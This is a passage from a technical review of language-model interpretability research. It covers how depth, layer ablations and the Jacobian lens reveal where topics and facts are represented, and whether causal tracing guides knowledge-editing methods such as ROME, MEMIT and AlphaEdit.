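The four stages came from a simpler experiment on eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. To delete layer l, Lad and colleagues set h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) at every position, so the layer added nothing to the residual stream. To swap two neighbouring layers, they ran layer l + 1 before layer l. After these changes, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. That range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or moving it ruined every model's predictions. Changing the last layers also did more damage than changing the middle ones.

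The middle layers may still matter a lot for facts. Most words in ordinary text don't depend on any particular fact, so a model that couldn't recall where the Space Needle is would still predict "the" and "of" correctly. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the top predictions in early layers are mostly common words, which deeper layers replace with words that fit the context. When the answer to a factual question took several tokens, the first token needed more layers than the rest. Recalling a fact doesn't require most layers, as Hochman and colleagues found, so deleting one layer will often miss the ones that matter.

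A single middle layer can also be essential. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from OLMo, a 32-layer model, and measured the loss of accuracy on ten datasets. Removing layer 16 lowered accuracy by 66% on average. Removing layer 14 lowered it by about 41% on mathematics problems but only about 1% on programming tasks. Layer 16 had seemed unimportant by a common measure, the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. Hinostroza and colleagues explain that a layer can make a small change that later layers amplify.

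### What later tokens need

A hidden state contributes to the prediction at its own position and supplies information that attention can carry to later positions. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, separated these roles in Llama-3.1-70B by skipping a layer at the earlier positions of a text and measuring how much the computation at later positions changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the top. But the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the prediction at the current position.

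So any information that later tokens use from "le", such as the city, should be present at that token by about the middle of the network. This would explain why the recall site at the last subject token comes before the late layers in all the models tested. But Csordás and colleagues ran most of their experiments on ten mathematics problems, which rarely require stored facts, so the link to factual recall is tentative.

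Researchers disagree about what happens before the midpoint. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, divide the network into three phases: broad mixing between tokens in the first 20% of layers, compression with little mixing up to the 85% mark, and refinement in the remaining layers. Lad and colleagues instead describe early attention as local.

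The two descriptions are partly compatible because they use different measures. Suppose a head gives half of its attention to the five latest tokens and spreads the rest evenly over 95 others. It counts as local by the share of attention on recent tokens, but also as broad by entropy, which is 82% of the maximum. The pattern also varies between models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that Llama models can also mix strongly in the middle layers.

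Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure compression across all positions together, so one very large state can account for most of it. If the first state in a 100-token text is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, at least 99.99% of the total squared length lies in one direction, however varied the other 99 states are. In the middle layers, the state at the first token often does become enormous, and many heads attend to that token, which adds almost nothing to the other positions. When the researchers removed the MLP output that creates this state in Llama-3-8B, the heads stopped attending to the first token and most of the compression disappeared. Compression in this sense therefore doesn't show that the other positions have lost information about topics or facts.

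### When distant text begins to matter

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested how local the early layers are in a follow-up to its study of athletes. The researchers ran a model on ordinary texts and saved the hidden state at a token. They then ran the model again on only the five most recent tokens and compared the two states at each layer, using cosine similarity after subtracting the average state. A similarity of 1 would mean the deleted text made no difference.

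Squaring the similarity makes it easier to interpret. If a state held 100 independent pieces of information of equal size, a similarity of 0.9 would mean the two versions share about 81 of them, because 0.9² is 0.81.

Similarity was highest in the earliest layers, fell gradually until about layer 10 and then levelled off, with a small rise in the last layer. Layer 10 is about a third of the way through Pythia-2.8B, the main model in the study of athletes. Similarity was below 1 even in the earliest layers, so they use some distant text. They also combine nearby tokens. When the researchers kept only the current token, similarity was already much lower after the first layer, so the current token's dominance doesn't fully explain the high similarity early on.

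Punctuation and common words depended on distant text in earlier layers than other words did. The researchers suggest that the model first has to combine pieces of longer words with their neighbours, while it can add wider context to a comma or "the" straight away. This fits the finding that punctuation holds a lot of readable context.

The test also helps explain why topic probes can succeed at every depth. A probe that reads the average of a document's states gets information from every word, even at the first layer, where each state mostly reflects its own token and a few neighbours. By the middle layers, a single state can reflect the whole passage, so probes at the two depths can be equally accurate for different reasons.

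### Peaks that are almost flat

If the middle layers build up meaning, relations between words should be easiest to read there. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) tested this on Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They put pairs of words into neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B", averaged the hidden states over all tokens, and used a linear probe to classify each pair as synonyms, opposites, a specific term followed by a more general one, the reverse, or unrelated words.

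To summarize where a relation is readable, they used a centre of mass:

centre of mass = Σ l × a(l) / Σ a(l)

Here a(l) is the probe's accuracy at layer l, and dividing by the number of the last layer scales the result to between 0 and 1. The centres were near 0.5 for every relation and model, which Diera and Scherp take as evidence that most of the signal is in the middle layers.

A flat profile would also have a centre of 0.5. In a 32-layer model, accuracy that rose steadily from 0.6 at the first layer to 0.8 at the last would have a centre of about 0.53, even though it peaked at the last layer. The measured profiles were fairly flat. In Llama, accuracy averaged 0.72 across layers for synonyms, with a peak of 0.74, and 0.91 for opposites, with a peak of 0.98. Across the three models, the peaks were 0.02 to 0.09 above the average, and the peak layer varied with no consistent order. The results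 show that the middle layers contain information about these relations, but not that it is concentrated there.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) offers stronger evidence that the middle layers are distinctive. It examines several Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. This method translates a hidden state into words that the state would make the model more likely, on average, to produce now or later.

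The usual way to convert a hidden state into word predictions works poorly in early layers, because later layers change how the model represents information. The J-lens estimates that change. For each number in a hidden state, it measures how a tiny increase changes every number in the final state, at the same position and at later ones. These effects form a table called the Jacobian. If raising one number by 0.01 raises a number in the final state by 0.002, the corresponding entry is 0.2.

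Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer:

J(l) = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)], with t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(l) h))

Here t and t′ are positions, norm is the model's final normalization step, and W_U turns a final state into scores for the vocabulary. Averaging removes effects that depend on a particular prompt. Each vocabulary token then has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of states formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25.

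In the first third of the network, the J-lens gave mostly meaningless words. From about 38% to 92% of the depth, it gave words for concepts that the text implied, including some that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The top word in these layers also tended to persist from one position to the next, as a topic would. In the last layers, the J-lens mainly gave the next token.

After a list of eight animals, the J-lens produced mostly animal words, including animals that had not yet appeared. After a single colour, it produced mostly colour words instead. When the words in a list were unrelated, only about six were present in the J-space at a time. The J-space therefore seems to represent a shared category more easily than a collection of separate items.

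The start of the band could be an artefact of the J-lens, which might fail in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also ran a test without the lens. They replaced a country's starting vector with mixtures of two countries' vectors in varying proportions. In early layers, the state changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This supports a real change at about that depth, at least for country names.

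### Swapping and removing concepts

The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in the hidden states, after subtracting what random directions would explain. To test whether the model uses this small part, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another by measuring how much of each concept's J-lens vector a hidden state contained and swapping the two amounts. They left the rest of the state unchanged.

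The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify the animal as a spider without naming it. When researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps of this kind in Sonnet 4.5 produced the answer that matched the substituted concept 70% of the time.

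The part of the state outside the J-space had less influence on the answer. For a larger set of 90 questions, the researchers built a vector for each unspoken concept without using the J-lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the outside part. The second figure fell to 6% when they prevented the outside part from changing the J-space in later layers.

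Another experiment used passages that never name the language they are written in. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the model's answer about which language a passage was in. When asked for a famous author in that language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The model therefore uses information about the language in at least two ways, only one of which depends on the J-space.

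Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 still did nearly as well on MMLU, judging sentiment and finding answers in a given text, but it got almost none of the two-step questions right. Most next-token predictions in ordinary documents changed little. The ones that changed included some where the model had to work out the topic of a clinical paper or the historical setting of a speech.

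The researchers list one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need the J-space, but their results only partly support this. MMLU provides four answers to choose from, whereas TriviaQA requires a model to produce the answer itself. On TriviaQA, removing the J-space left Sonnet 4.5 well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Exchanging "France" for "China" could also change the answer to simple prompts such as "the capital of France is". Of 192 such exchanges, involving countries, animals, months and numbers, 76 produced the matching answer. The J-space therefore seems to matter for some simple recall. Removing it at the subject's tokens might remove attributes that attention would otherwise extract from them.

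### Reservations about a workspace

The paper compares the J-space to global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when a shared system of limited capacity makes it available to many separate brain processes. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory, find many parallels but also several differences.

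Dehaene and Naccache's theory predicts that information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. An early draft of the paper did not show this, and they think it has still not been fully demonstrated, although the experiment with mixed countries, added later, suggests it. They also note that about 25 active concepts would far exceed the three or four items people can hold in working memory. The later list experiments suggest that many of the 25 are facets of the same idea, with only one or two ideas per layer.

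Transformers also differ from the brain in design. A transformer has no recurrent activity that could sustain a thought by itself, and Claude has no body or lasting memory of events. The brain's workspace has dedicated neurons, according to the theory, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same hidden states that hold everything else. So when we find a concept in the J-space, we learn more about its format than its location.

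### How a concept reaches the question

Gurnee and colleagues left open how information gets into this format. It might already be present at the position where the model answers and need only a gate to admit it, or attention might have to bring it there. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) tested these possibilities with prompts that contained a table assigning letters to languages, followed by a passage in one of those languages. One question asked for the letter that matched the passage's language. A control question, for which the language was irrelevant, asked whether the passage contained a question mark.

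In Qwen3.6-27B, a single linear probe could read the language from activations at the question under every condition, with an accuracy of 0.58 for the control question and 0.81 when the model had to name the language, compared with at most 0.09 for shuffled labels. But the J-lens ranked the language higher when the task required it. A probe can therefore decode a concept even when the concept is harder to read in the form that the model can state.

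To find where that form arises, Mazaheri copied states at the question from a prompt whose passage was in another language, then measured how far this had moved the J-lens reading towards that language a few layers later. The effect at layer 39 of 64 was at least 17 times as large as at any tested depth below the main window. Copying only the attention output at that layer gave 85% of the effect of copying the whole state, and no MLP output tested in the window helped. The peak was about a seventh as sharp for the control question. These results favour gathering by attention over a gate at the question, although a gate might still control what attention gathers.

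Copying whole states also changed the answers. At 56% to 66% of the model's depth, it often made the model choose the letter that its own table assigned to the other language. The same happened in Gemma-4-31B at 60%. In deeper layers, copying mostly disrupted the task, so those answers are hard to interpret.

A passage's language is like its topic in that almost every word gives evidence of it. The experiment shows that this kind of information can become concentrated near a question when the model has to use it. Mazaheri could not trace the information to any particular part of the passage, but doesn't take this as proof that it is spread across the passage.

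The experiment also shows that the J-lens reading can shift a lot without an equally large effect on behaviour. On 80 pairs of prompts, copying the attention output at layer 39 clearly moved the reading towards the other language, but changed the answer to the matching letter only once. Copying the whole state at that layer changed the answer to the matching letter 29 times.

### Topics and facts in the same experiment

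No published study appears to have measured both topic information and factual recall in the same model with the same method.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probed diffusion language models for topic and for sentiment. The table shows where accuracy was highest, counting layers from 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 12 | layer 8 (84.7%) | layer 11 (79.1%) |
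| Dream | 28 | layer 17 (98.2%) | layer 23 (95.3%) |
| LLaDA | 32 | layer 23 (98.1%) | layer 28 (95.7%) |

The paper suggests that accuracy peaks later for topic than for sentiment because topic depends on more tokens. But the sentiment curves are nearly flat around their peaks, so the exact peak layers mean little. In LLaDA, for example, sentiment accuracy was still 98.0% at layer 26. The test did not include facts.

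Some studies compare facts with properties other than topic. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes could tell true from false factual statements almost perfectly in early to middle layers, but needed much later layers for arithmetic. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that the signal for truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B was strongest in the middle of the network, while the signals for toxicity and sentiment were strongest later. Judging whether a statement is true is easier than producing its missing object, and Ravfogel and colleagues could read that object best in the second half of the network.

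*Density Field State Space Models* (2026) comes close to a direct comparison, though in Mamba-2 rather than a transformer. Prompts from the same category of knowledge were most alike at layer 3 of 48, while the model retrieved the facts at layers 25 to 35. But the early grouping depended on wording. Categories whose prompts shared one template, such as "The capital of X is", separated from the others immediately, while physics, medicine and music, which had varied templates, never formed clear groups.

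Wording can also make the results of probes for facts misleading. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) probed for confidence signals on factual questions and usually found them within the first 5% of model depth. A model given only the set of words in each question predicted the same labels about as well.

A proper comparison would need passages in which topic and fact vary independently. Researchers could write passages that pair each of four landmarks in different cities, such as the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower, with each of four topics (engineering, food, crime and sport), without naming the city. The topic would then give no clue to the location, and guessing would be equally successful for both properties. Researchers could then train the same kind of probe for topic and for city at every layer and position, with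 an untrained model and static word embeddings as baselines.

Researchers could test whether the model uses this information by exchanging hidden states between passages at one position, then two, four, eight and so on, always leaving out the final position. They could measure the effect on the fact as the logit difference between two cities, and the effect on the topic as the logit difference between words typical of two topics. If the hypothesis is right, exchanging states in the middle layers should change the city as soon as the last subject token is included, but change the topic only gradually as the number of positions grows.

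## Does finding a fact tell you where to edit it?

If GPT-2 XL recalls the Space Needle's location in its middle MLPs at the token "le", changing the weights of one of those MLPs should change the answer. Researchers call this approach locate-then-edit. It could correct outdated facts with little compute, without retraining the model. Editing the weights also tests the account of recall that Meng and colleagues based on causal tracing.

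### The MLP as a key-value memory

An MLP in a GPT model applies one matrix, then a nonlinear function, then a second matrix W. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that returns a value v when it receives a key k, so that Wk = v. The key identifies the subject, and the value encodes what the model recalls about that subject. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), has three steps.

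ROME first finds the subject's key. It runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end with the subject's name and averages the inputs to W at the last subject token. The average is more reliable than a single reading because the state at "le" depends on the text before the name.

Next, ROME searches for a value that expresses the new fact. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, it keeps all the weights fixed and adjusts the MLP's output at "le" by gradient descent until the model completes the prompt with "Paris". The search also penalizes changes in what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower.

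Finally, ROME changes W so that the key k* produces the value v* exactly, while disturbing the layer's other associations as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C, which is proportional to the uncentred covariance of the keys, records which keys the layer usually receives. ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one.

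Suppose W and C are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, the key is (1, 0) and the new value is (0, 2). The old value is (1, 0), so Λ is (−1, 2), and the update adds −1 and 2 to the first column of W. The new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). It sends (1, 0) to (0, 2), as intended, and still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1). But it also changes the output for the neighbouring key (0.6, 0.8) from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 2). If that key stood for another tower in Seattle, the edit would have changed that tower's stored location too.

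The covariance term reduces this spill-over for keys that the layer receives often. Suppose the layer receives (0.6, 0.8) nine times for each time it receives (1, 0) or (0, 1). C then has rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76), and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0.64) and (2, −0.28). The neighbour (0.6, 0.8) now returns (0.51, 0.98), close to its original value. The edit instead disturbs the rarer key (0, 1), which returns (0.64, −0.28). This example has only two dimensions in which to spread the disturbance, whereas a key in GPT-2 XL has thousands.

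### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

MEMIT, a later method from the same group, can insert thousands of facts at once. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* gives its update as

Δ = R K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts, and R contains the differences between their desired and current values. The update is a compromise between old and new associations. In the example with identity matrices, the update would move the value for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 1). A setting controls how much weight the old associations get. MEMIT also spreads the change over several neighbouring layers, starting with the lowest and recalculating the remaining difference after each one.

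AlphaEdit restricts the update to directions that leave the values of a set of protected keys unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, protecting (0, 1) would still allow the edit, but protecting both (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) would rule out any change. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains that this protection is only approximate because AlphaEdit has to estimate the safe directions from a limited sample of keys.

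Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit, but they may also check the choice directly. For edits to Gemma-2-2B, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) chose layers 3 to 10 because severing the MLPs there had a much larger effect than severing attention. It also compared eight candidate ranges by applying MEMIT to the same 1,000 facts in each.

### Edits succeed where tracing finds little

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false facts from CounterFact. After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new object a higher probability than the old one on 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of reworded ones. On prompts about similar subjects, where the answers should not have changed, it gave the correct object the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did worse on both reworded prompts (87.9%) and similar subjects (40.4%).

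They also tried editing at different layers and tokens. On average, edits worked best at the last subject token and carried over to reworded prompts best around layer 18, within the range that tracing had identified. They took this as confirmation that the MLPs there store the facts.

The agreement held for averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether it also held for single facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, then edited each one separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. For many facts, the tracing effects were strongest outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

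They measured success with a rewrite score, which is the increase in the new object's probability divided by the largest possible increase. For example, raising the probability from 1% to 80.2% gives a score of 0.8. If tracing identifies the best place to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to rewrite there. But the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

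Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict the score across all the edits. The choice of layer alone gave an R² of 0.947, and adding the tracing effect raised it only to 0.948. The tracing effect alone gave 0.016.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the 0.947 probably reflects the difference between that layer and all the others. Scores near the maximum also leave little for tracing to explain. Reworded prompts provide a better test, since the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in their scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3%. The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

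### Erasing and strengthening facts

Replacing a fact may be the wrong test, because a new fact might work from a layer that never held the old one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other kinds of edit, each closer to causal tracing in some respect:

- Tracing Reversal makes the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject.
- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of the true answer.
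- Fact Amplification raises the probability of the true answer.
- Fact Forcing makes the model give the true answer even when noise hides the subject.

The table gives the R² for rewrite scores with two of the four editing methods they tried.

| Kind of edit | ROME, layer only | ROME, layer and tracing | Fine-tuning five layers, layer only | Fine-tuning five layers, layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
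| Replacing a fact | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Tracing Reversal | 0.294 | 0.310 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Fact Erasure | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| Fact Amplification | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.424 | 0.436 |
| Fact Forcing | 0.422 | 0.425 | 0.634 | 0.666 |

The largest gain from tracing was 3.2 percentage points, for Fact Forcing, which has little practical use. The result for erasure is more surprising, because knowing where a fact is stored should help most when you want to remove it.

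Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up over many others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they add that later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters. This is less of a problem if neighbouring middle layers can trade places, and when Lad and colleagues swapped such layers, their models kept most of their top predictions.

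ROME's search for a value also helps explain the result. It looks for any output that makes the model predict "Paris", given everything the other layers add. That output only has to outweigh the association with Seattle, so the edit can work without finding or removing that association.

The result is also partly consistent with the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that the middle MLPs are interchangeable as stores of facts. If so, the layer where a fact is stored wouldn't determine where a new one could go. But edits also work well outside the middle layers, so the range of possible layers must be wider than they proposed.

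### Averages and single facts

Both sets of results can be correct. Suppose one fact traces to layer 14 and another to layer 18, but edits to the first work best at layer 18 and edits to the second at layer 14. The average is layer 16 for both tracing and editing, although tracing gave the wrong layer to edit for each fact. The layer that tracing identifies can also change when the same fact is reworded, so Benz and colleagues doubt that tracing can guide the choice of a single layer.

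Choosing a layer for each fact may not be worth the effort. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B using a variant of ROME. They compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best on average. On CounterFact, GPT-2 XL's rewrite accuracy was 98.7% with the single layer and 100% with the best layer for each fact. The best single layer depended much more on the model than on the dataset.

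Tracing was not the best way to find that layer. The gap was especially clear for GPT-2 XL on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies:

| How the layer was chosen | Rewrite accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 89.0% |
| Best single layer | 82.6% |
| Single layer chosen from gradients | 74.8% |
| Single layer chosen by causal tracing | 68.9% |

The gradient method calculates how a small change to each layer's weights would affect the model's loss on the old answer and on the new one, then chooses the layer where the two effects are most closely aligned. Across the editing methods and datasets that Datta and colleagues tried on GPT-2 XL, its overall score averaged only about 2% higher than tracing's. Tracing did better than choosing a layer at random. So tracing gives some guidance about which layer to edit for a model as a whole, even if it gives almost none for a particular fact.

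A successful edit is also weak evidence of where a fact is located. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied this with truthfulness instead of single facts. They used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a model based on Llama. Adding a simple "truthful" direction to the outputs of these heads improved the model's answers much more than doing the same at random heads.

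They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits at the 16 chosen heads now worked about as well as edits trained across all the heads, but so did many edits at random sets of 16. They also edited 24 heads one at a time. Five of these edits were just as effective, although probes had not done well on any of those five heads. The original advantage of the chosen heads had come from the editing method.

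This weakens the support that ROME's success gives to the recall account. Edits at the last subject token worked better than edits at other tokens, which is stronger evidence than success at one place alone. But ROME was designed for the last subject token, so the comparison may not show how well an edit could work elsewhere.

### The same position in masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models provide a useful check on the position. They start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over several steps. Attention runs in both directions, so every token in a name has access to the whole name, whereas in a GPT-like model the last token is the first that does.

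*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared two masked diffusion models with similar autoregressive models, which write from left to right. It paired LLaDA with Llama-3-8B, and Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, the model Dream was initialized from. In all four, MEMIT worked best at the last subject token. The table shows how often edits succeeded at different positions in three other diffusion models.

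| Model | First subject token | Last subject token | First token after the subject | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 68% | 95% | 41% | 52% |
| DiffuLLaMA | 65% | 96% | 33% | 0% |
| DiffuGPT-m | 62% | 91% | 65% | 25% |

In DiffuGPT-m, the largest tracing effect was at the first subject token, but edits still worked best at the last. DiffuLLaMA and DiffuGPT-m started from autoregressive models, so the advantage of editing at the last subject token may come from those models. LLaDA was trained from scratch as a diffusion model, so its results are stronger evidence that this position matters in models that don't work left to right.

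The evidence on layers is less consistent. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in later layers where tracing effects had declined. Faulty tracing probably doesn't explain this, since two other ways of locating facts in Dream each had a correlation of 0.98 with tracing. The layers with the largest tracing effects can therefore differ from the best layers to edit even when results are averaged across facts.

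### Answers of several tokens

Choosing the right position doesn't guarantee a successful edit either. Nearly all of CounterFact's answers are one token long, so *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also tested 200 facts at each of four answer lengths. The table shows how often the edited models produced the whole new answer. The corrected versions use a modified editing method, explained below.

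| Tokens in the answer | Llama-3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | – | 100% | 97% | – |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 87% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 76% | 97% | 47% | 90% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 34% | 80% |

MEMIT searches for a value that makes the model predict the whole answer while every answer token is masked. During generation, however, the model fills in some tokens before others, and the edit may not work once part of the answer is filled in. The researchers tested edits to LLaDA that had worked with the whole answer masked. When they revealed one correct token, the model got at least one of the remaining tokens wrong in 33% to 53% of cases. For instance, when the new answer was "trance", the model could produce "dance", which has the same second token.

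The correction edits the same layers as before, but it includes partly filled answers in the search for the value. It also uses more search steps, though these explain only a small part of the gain. For four-token answers in LLaDA, extra steps alone raised success from 27% to 39%, while the full correction raised it to 73%. The failure therefore came mostly from how the model generates an answer, which a fact's location doesn't predict.

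### Consequences that don't follow

Other failures are to be expected if an edit changes what the model recalls at a particular subject. Meng and colleagues note that ROME works in only one direction, so editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". The subject of the second sentence is "The iconic landmark in Seattle", and its last token gives the MLP a different key.

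The same applies to facts that should change as a consequence of an edit. An edit that gives someone a new mother should usually give that person's siblings the same mother, but the model looks up the siblings under their own names. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested such cases with the RippleEdits benchmark. When an edit had changed the original fact, Llama-3 gave the right logical consequences in 19% of tests and Qwen2.5 in 6%.

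The two models did better at combining the new fact with what they knew about its object, such as naming the country of someone's new birthplace (45% and 39%). Such questions still name the edited subject, so the model can start from the changed fact. They also recognized the edited fact every time the question used another name for the subject. The two names may end in different tokens, so the account can explain this only if the early layers give them similar keys. The tests cover just 100 edits per model, and only 44 of Llama-3's passed the initial check.

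An edit can also damage other facts about the same subject. ROME replaces the whole value for a subject, and that value may hold several attributes in superposition. Hase and colleagues tested for this damage by having GPT-J describe each subject before an edit and measuring how unlikely those descriptions became afterwards. Editing later layers generally did less damage than editing earlier ones, but earlier layers did better on most of their other scores. So the best layer to edit depends partly on which side effects matter most.

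General rules are harder to edit. Wang and colleagues traced a rule's formula and its worked instances to different layers, so they edited more than one group of layers to keep the forms of the rule consistent.

A different approach is to train the model on the new fact in context, which does not require finding where the model recalls the old one. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) presents new facts in stories and trains models on questions that require several steps of reasoning. This training carried over to the consequences of the new facts better than the methods it was compared with. Accuracy on earlier edits fell only modestly over five successive batches, and MMLU scores did not fall.

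### Many edits in a row

Even if every edit uses the right key, successive edits to one matrix can interfere with each other. In the worked example, the first edit sent (1, 0) to (0, 2) but also changed the value of its neighbour, (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a second ROME edit, still using the identity matrix for C, restores the neighbour's original value. The key (1, 0) then returns (0.36, 1.28) instead of (0, 2), so the second edit has partly undone the first.

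Solving for both edits together avoids this. A matrix with rows (0, 0.75) and (2, −0.5) gives both keys exactly the right values, but it also changes the output for (0, 1).

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports the same contrast in language models. After 10,000 sequential edits with leading methods, models lost earlier edits and general abilities, whereas making 10,000 edits in a single batch remained effective. The paper therefore proposes a sequential method that gives the same model after each step as making all the edits so far in a single batch. The diffusion study also found little cumulative damage from batches. General ability and fluency did not steadily decline as the number of simultaneous edits rose to 2,000.

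Researchers have offered more than one explanation for the damage from successive edits:

- *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) links it to changes in a weight matrix's dominant singular directions, along which the matrix has its largest effects. Filtering out the parts of an update that interfere with these directions preserved general abilities much better.
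- *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) points to directions in which the hidden states normally vary very little. A small edit can be large compared with the usual signal there, and repeated edits also cause the directions themselves to drift.
- *FedAlphaEdit* describes how the small leaks left by AlphaEdit's approximate protection add up over successive edits.

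These explanations are compatible because one is about the weights, another is about the hidden states, and the third is about a particular editing method. None of them depends on which token a fact is tied to. A fact can have its own position in the prompt and still share its weights with thousands of other facts.

### Representation shattering

A single edit can also do widespread damage. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three circles, each containing every entity in a different random order. The facts stated which entity was one to four places away from another, clockwise or anticlockwise. Before editing, the model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts in each circle, and its hidden states for the entities formed rings.

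Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to correct facts that the model had learned wrongly. The corrections lowered recall by about 22 percentage points on average. The loss was about the same in all three circles, although each edit concerned only one of them.

They also replaced correct facts with false ones. An edit's distance is the number of places between the old answer and the new one. The table shows the effect on a circle that ROME was supposed to leave unchanged. The distortion measure compares the distances between all pairs of entities' hidden states before and after the edit, and is 0 if no distance changes.

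| Distance of the edit | Change in recall (percentage points) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.80 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.84 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.32 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.28 |

The farther an edit moved an entity, the more it distorted the rings, and most of the damage had already appeared at a distance of two. Across the corrective edits, the distortion explained about 90% of the variance in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905). Nishi and colleagues call this effect representation shattering. They see the results as strong evidence that the distortion causes the loss, but do not claim proof.

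Their explanation is that a transformer represents many entities and facts in overlapping subspaces. Changing how the weights respond to one entity therefore moves others that use the same directions, much as the edit to (1, 0) also moved (0.6, 0.8). If we treat the MLP as a memory, we should expect spill-over between similar keys, but we could not infer from the fact's position that it would reach all three circles.

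The transformer was tiny, so its facts may have had to share space more than they would in a large model. Nishi and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, using MEMIT to make 36 edits to its facts about the order of the months. For example, they changed the month eight months after January from September to August, July or June. As the new answers moved farther from the true ones, the ring formed by the months became more distorted, and the model's accuracy on a broad reasoning benchmark gradually declined.

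A fact's links to other facts may therefore predict an edit's side effects better than the layer where the model recalls the fact. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) measures how strongly the representations of two facts are entangled and uses the result to predict how much an edit to one will disturb the other.

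## Do these findings help retrieve knowledge?

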